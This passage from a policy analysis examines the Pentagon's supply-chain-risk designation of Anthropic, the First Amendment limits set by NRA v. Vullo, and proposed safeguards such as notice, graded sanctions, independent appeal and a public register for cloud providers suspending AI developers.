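The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

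As of early December 2026, no decision on the request had been made public. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, but Lin's ruling had set aside the other designation and the ban on commercial activity.

### What NRA v. Vullo forbids

The US Constitution limits an official's power to punish a critic by pressuring its suppliers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views. It alleged that she had offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurance market Lloyd's if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such conduct, if proved, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

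Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to cut ties with it, but they may not coerce those companies in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider how much power the official has over the company, the wording and tone of the message, whether it mentioned consequences, and whether the company took it as a threat. On the same principle, an official couldn't threaten Amazon to make it drop a lab for criticising the government.

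Lin cited *Vullo* when the government argued that the dispute concerned only a contract, not speech. Lin also distinguished between the government as a customer and as a sovereign. As a customer, it has considerable freedom to end a contract or choose another supplier. When it tells private companies to boycott a developer, it is using sovereign power, and courts allow it much less room to punish speech.

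The protection is weaker against procurement and security decisions. A developer has to show that the government punished it for its speech, and the two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic had shown this, on largely the same facts. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. An official could exploit that reasoning by demanding a term that a critic is certain to refuse.

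Judges also hesitate to overrule the military. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, weighing the needs of an active conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Vullo* would not help a developer whose cloud provider voluntarily dropped it to stay on good terms with officials.

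The government could also use the 2018 law against clouds directly. The law covers cloud computing services, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). A cloud with the right to suspend customers over safety would have more power to deny a product's function than Anthropic had over the military's copies of Claude. No known ruling has tested this, but on the majority's reading, the Pentagon could perhaps label that cloud a supply-chain risk, and so pressure clouds to drop safety terms it disliked.

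Supporters of the Pentagon's position worry more about the private company's power. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, argued that a company can decline the government's business but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The same objection would apply to a neutral cloud provider that imposed its own safety terms on a lab the military used.

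### Would separation make abuse less likely?

Khan favours structural separation partly because it keeps private power from becoming too concentrated, and Narechania and Sitaraman would add a duty to serve all lawful customers. A cloud provider without an AI lab has no rival model to promote, so it has less reason to disguise a commercial attack as a safety decision. Microsoft had such a reason in February because it holds a large stake in OpenAI, which announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Microsoft still took Anthropic's side, but another company in its position might not have.

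One worry is that a government could easily direct a few neutral clouds under one regulator. Each cloud would depend on the regulator for its licence, and none would have an investment in the developer to defend. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, supports using compute to govern AI but warns that poorly designed schemes could centralise power.

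Suppose an official threatens to withdraw business that earns a cloud provider $2 billion a year unless it drops a developer that earns it $1.5 billion. A neutral provider, with no stake in the developer, loses less by complying. A provider that would also lose $1 billion on its shares in the developer would lose $2.5 billion by complying, so it refuses. Amazon and Google both had billions invested in Anthropic when Hegseth announced the ban, so their sticking with Anthropic is weak evidence of what a neutral provider would have done.

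A developer is also safer when more clouds might defy the official. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one keeps serving the developer is about 49% with three clouds (1 − 0.8^3) and about 93% with twelve. Real clouds would face the same threat, however, and might all give in together. Separation alone would not change the number of clouds.

Uniform terms could remove a safeguard against abuse, because a cloud provider that departs from them can shelter a developer the government is persecuting as well as a careless one. A law that left developers no alternative provider would have to replace that safeguard.

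### When the cut-off is a mistake

Honest enforcement can also cut off innocent customers. Suppose clouds check 200 large jobs in a year, and four break the terms. If the check catches all four but wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it produces about six false alarms. Clouds that suspended service after every alarm would cut off more innocent customers than guilty ones.

If a cloud provider wrongly stops a training run, the developer bears most of the loss, but wrongly stopping a model in use also hurts other businesses. The Pentagon dispute caused disruption even though Claude kept running. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge*, many legal-software companies build on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one of them, Filevine, began an urgent review of the decision's effects. The trade associations' brief described cancelled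 contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray".

The Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude quickly. The military still used it in the attack on Iran after the designation, according to a Washington Post report that The Decoder cites. If a cloud provider had switched off the chips, Claude would have stopped answering immediately.

### Safeguards

Some protections against abuse already exist, but they are scattered among contracts and bills that mostly serve other purposes.

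| Safeguard | Possible rule | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | A cloud may suspend a developer only for breaches listed in advance | Clouds publish acceptable use policies, but with broad wording; the Vanderbilt bill would make them publish their policies on denying service |
| Notice | Written reasons and ten days to reply, except in an emergency | Google usually warns customers first; AWS and CoreWeave can suspend service immediately |
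| Graded sanctions | A query, then a hold on new chips, then a pause of one job, then suspension of the account | Meta gets a chance to fix a serious breach before termination; no known cloud contract has a full scale for safety breaches |
| Outside appeal | An independent panel can restore service within days | None known; Google handles appeals itself, and the Vanderbilt bill would allow lawsuits |
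| Wind-down | Models in use keep running for 90 days unless they pose an immediate danger | AWS gives 30 days' notice, and SpaceX must give Anthropic 90, when ending a contract without a breach |
| Record of suspensions | A public register gives the date, reason and outcome of each one | None known |
| Limits on reading | A cloud may use its own usage records but not open code, data or models | OpenAI's contract lets CoreWeave access its data only when the law or a regulator requires it; Meta's allows more |

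CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also protects OpenAI well against informal pressure from officials. A social media post or a phone call wouldn't let CoreWeave suspend service, because neither is a formal order. A law could keep this protection while also letting cloud providers act on defined safety breaches, which the contract doesn't allow.

Appeals to an independent panel would do the most to prevent abuse. A cloud provider could pause a job on its own, but the pause would end after 72 hours unless the panel confirmed it. Only the panel could require other providers to refuse the developer too, so one provider acting in error or out of spite couldn't shut the developer out everywhere. Panel members would need fixed terms and funding from a levy, so that neither the providers nor a government could easily replace them.

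The speed of a review matters as much as its independence. In the earlier example of a training run on 100,000 chips, a 72-hour pause would lose 7.2 million chip-hours. Anthropic waited 27 days from Hegseth's announcement to Lin's injunction, and a pause that long would lose the same run almost 65 million chip-hours.

Notice gives a developer the chance to correct a mistake before it does damage. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the Pentagon's misunderstanding about access to its models. The 2018 law normally requires 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, as TechNet points out, but the Pentagon claimed urgency and skipped this step. The appeals court considered any error harmless because Anthropic was able to respond afterwards. An emergency exception in a compute law would therefore need a short, fixed time limit, or officials could use it routinely.

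A wind-down period would protect users, but it would also give a dangerous model more time to do harm. One compromise is to stop the developer from training its next model but let the current one keep running, unless it is the source of the danger. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a related safeguard. It would have required developers to consider the risk to critical infrastructure before a full shutdown, but it didn't put the same duty on the operators of computing clusters.

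Limits on what a provider may read would stop it from using a safety check to copy a rival's work or search the rival's customers' data. If a case depended on the code or the model, the panel could send its own inspectors under a duty of confidentiality.

A public register would help most against pressure that officials apply in private. Hegseth announced the ban in a social media post, so the public knew who had ordered it. If an official privately called three cloud companies and asked each to find a reason to drop the same developer, the register would at least show three suspensions in one week.
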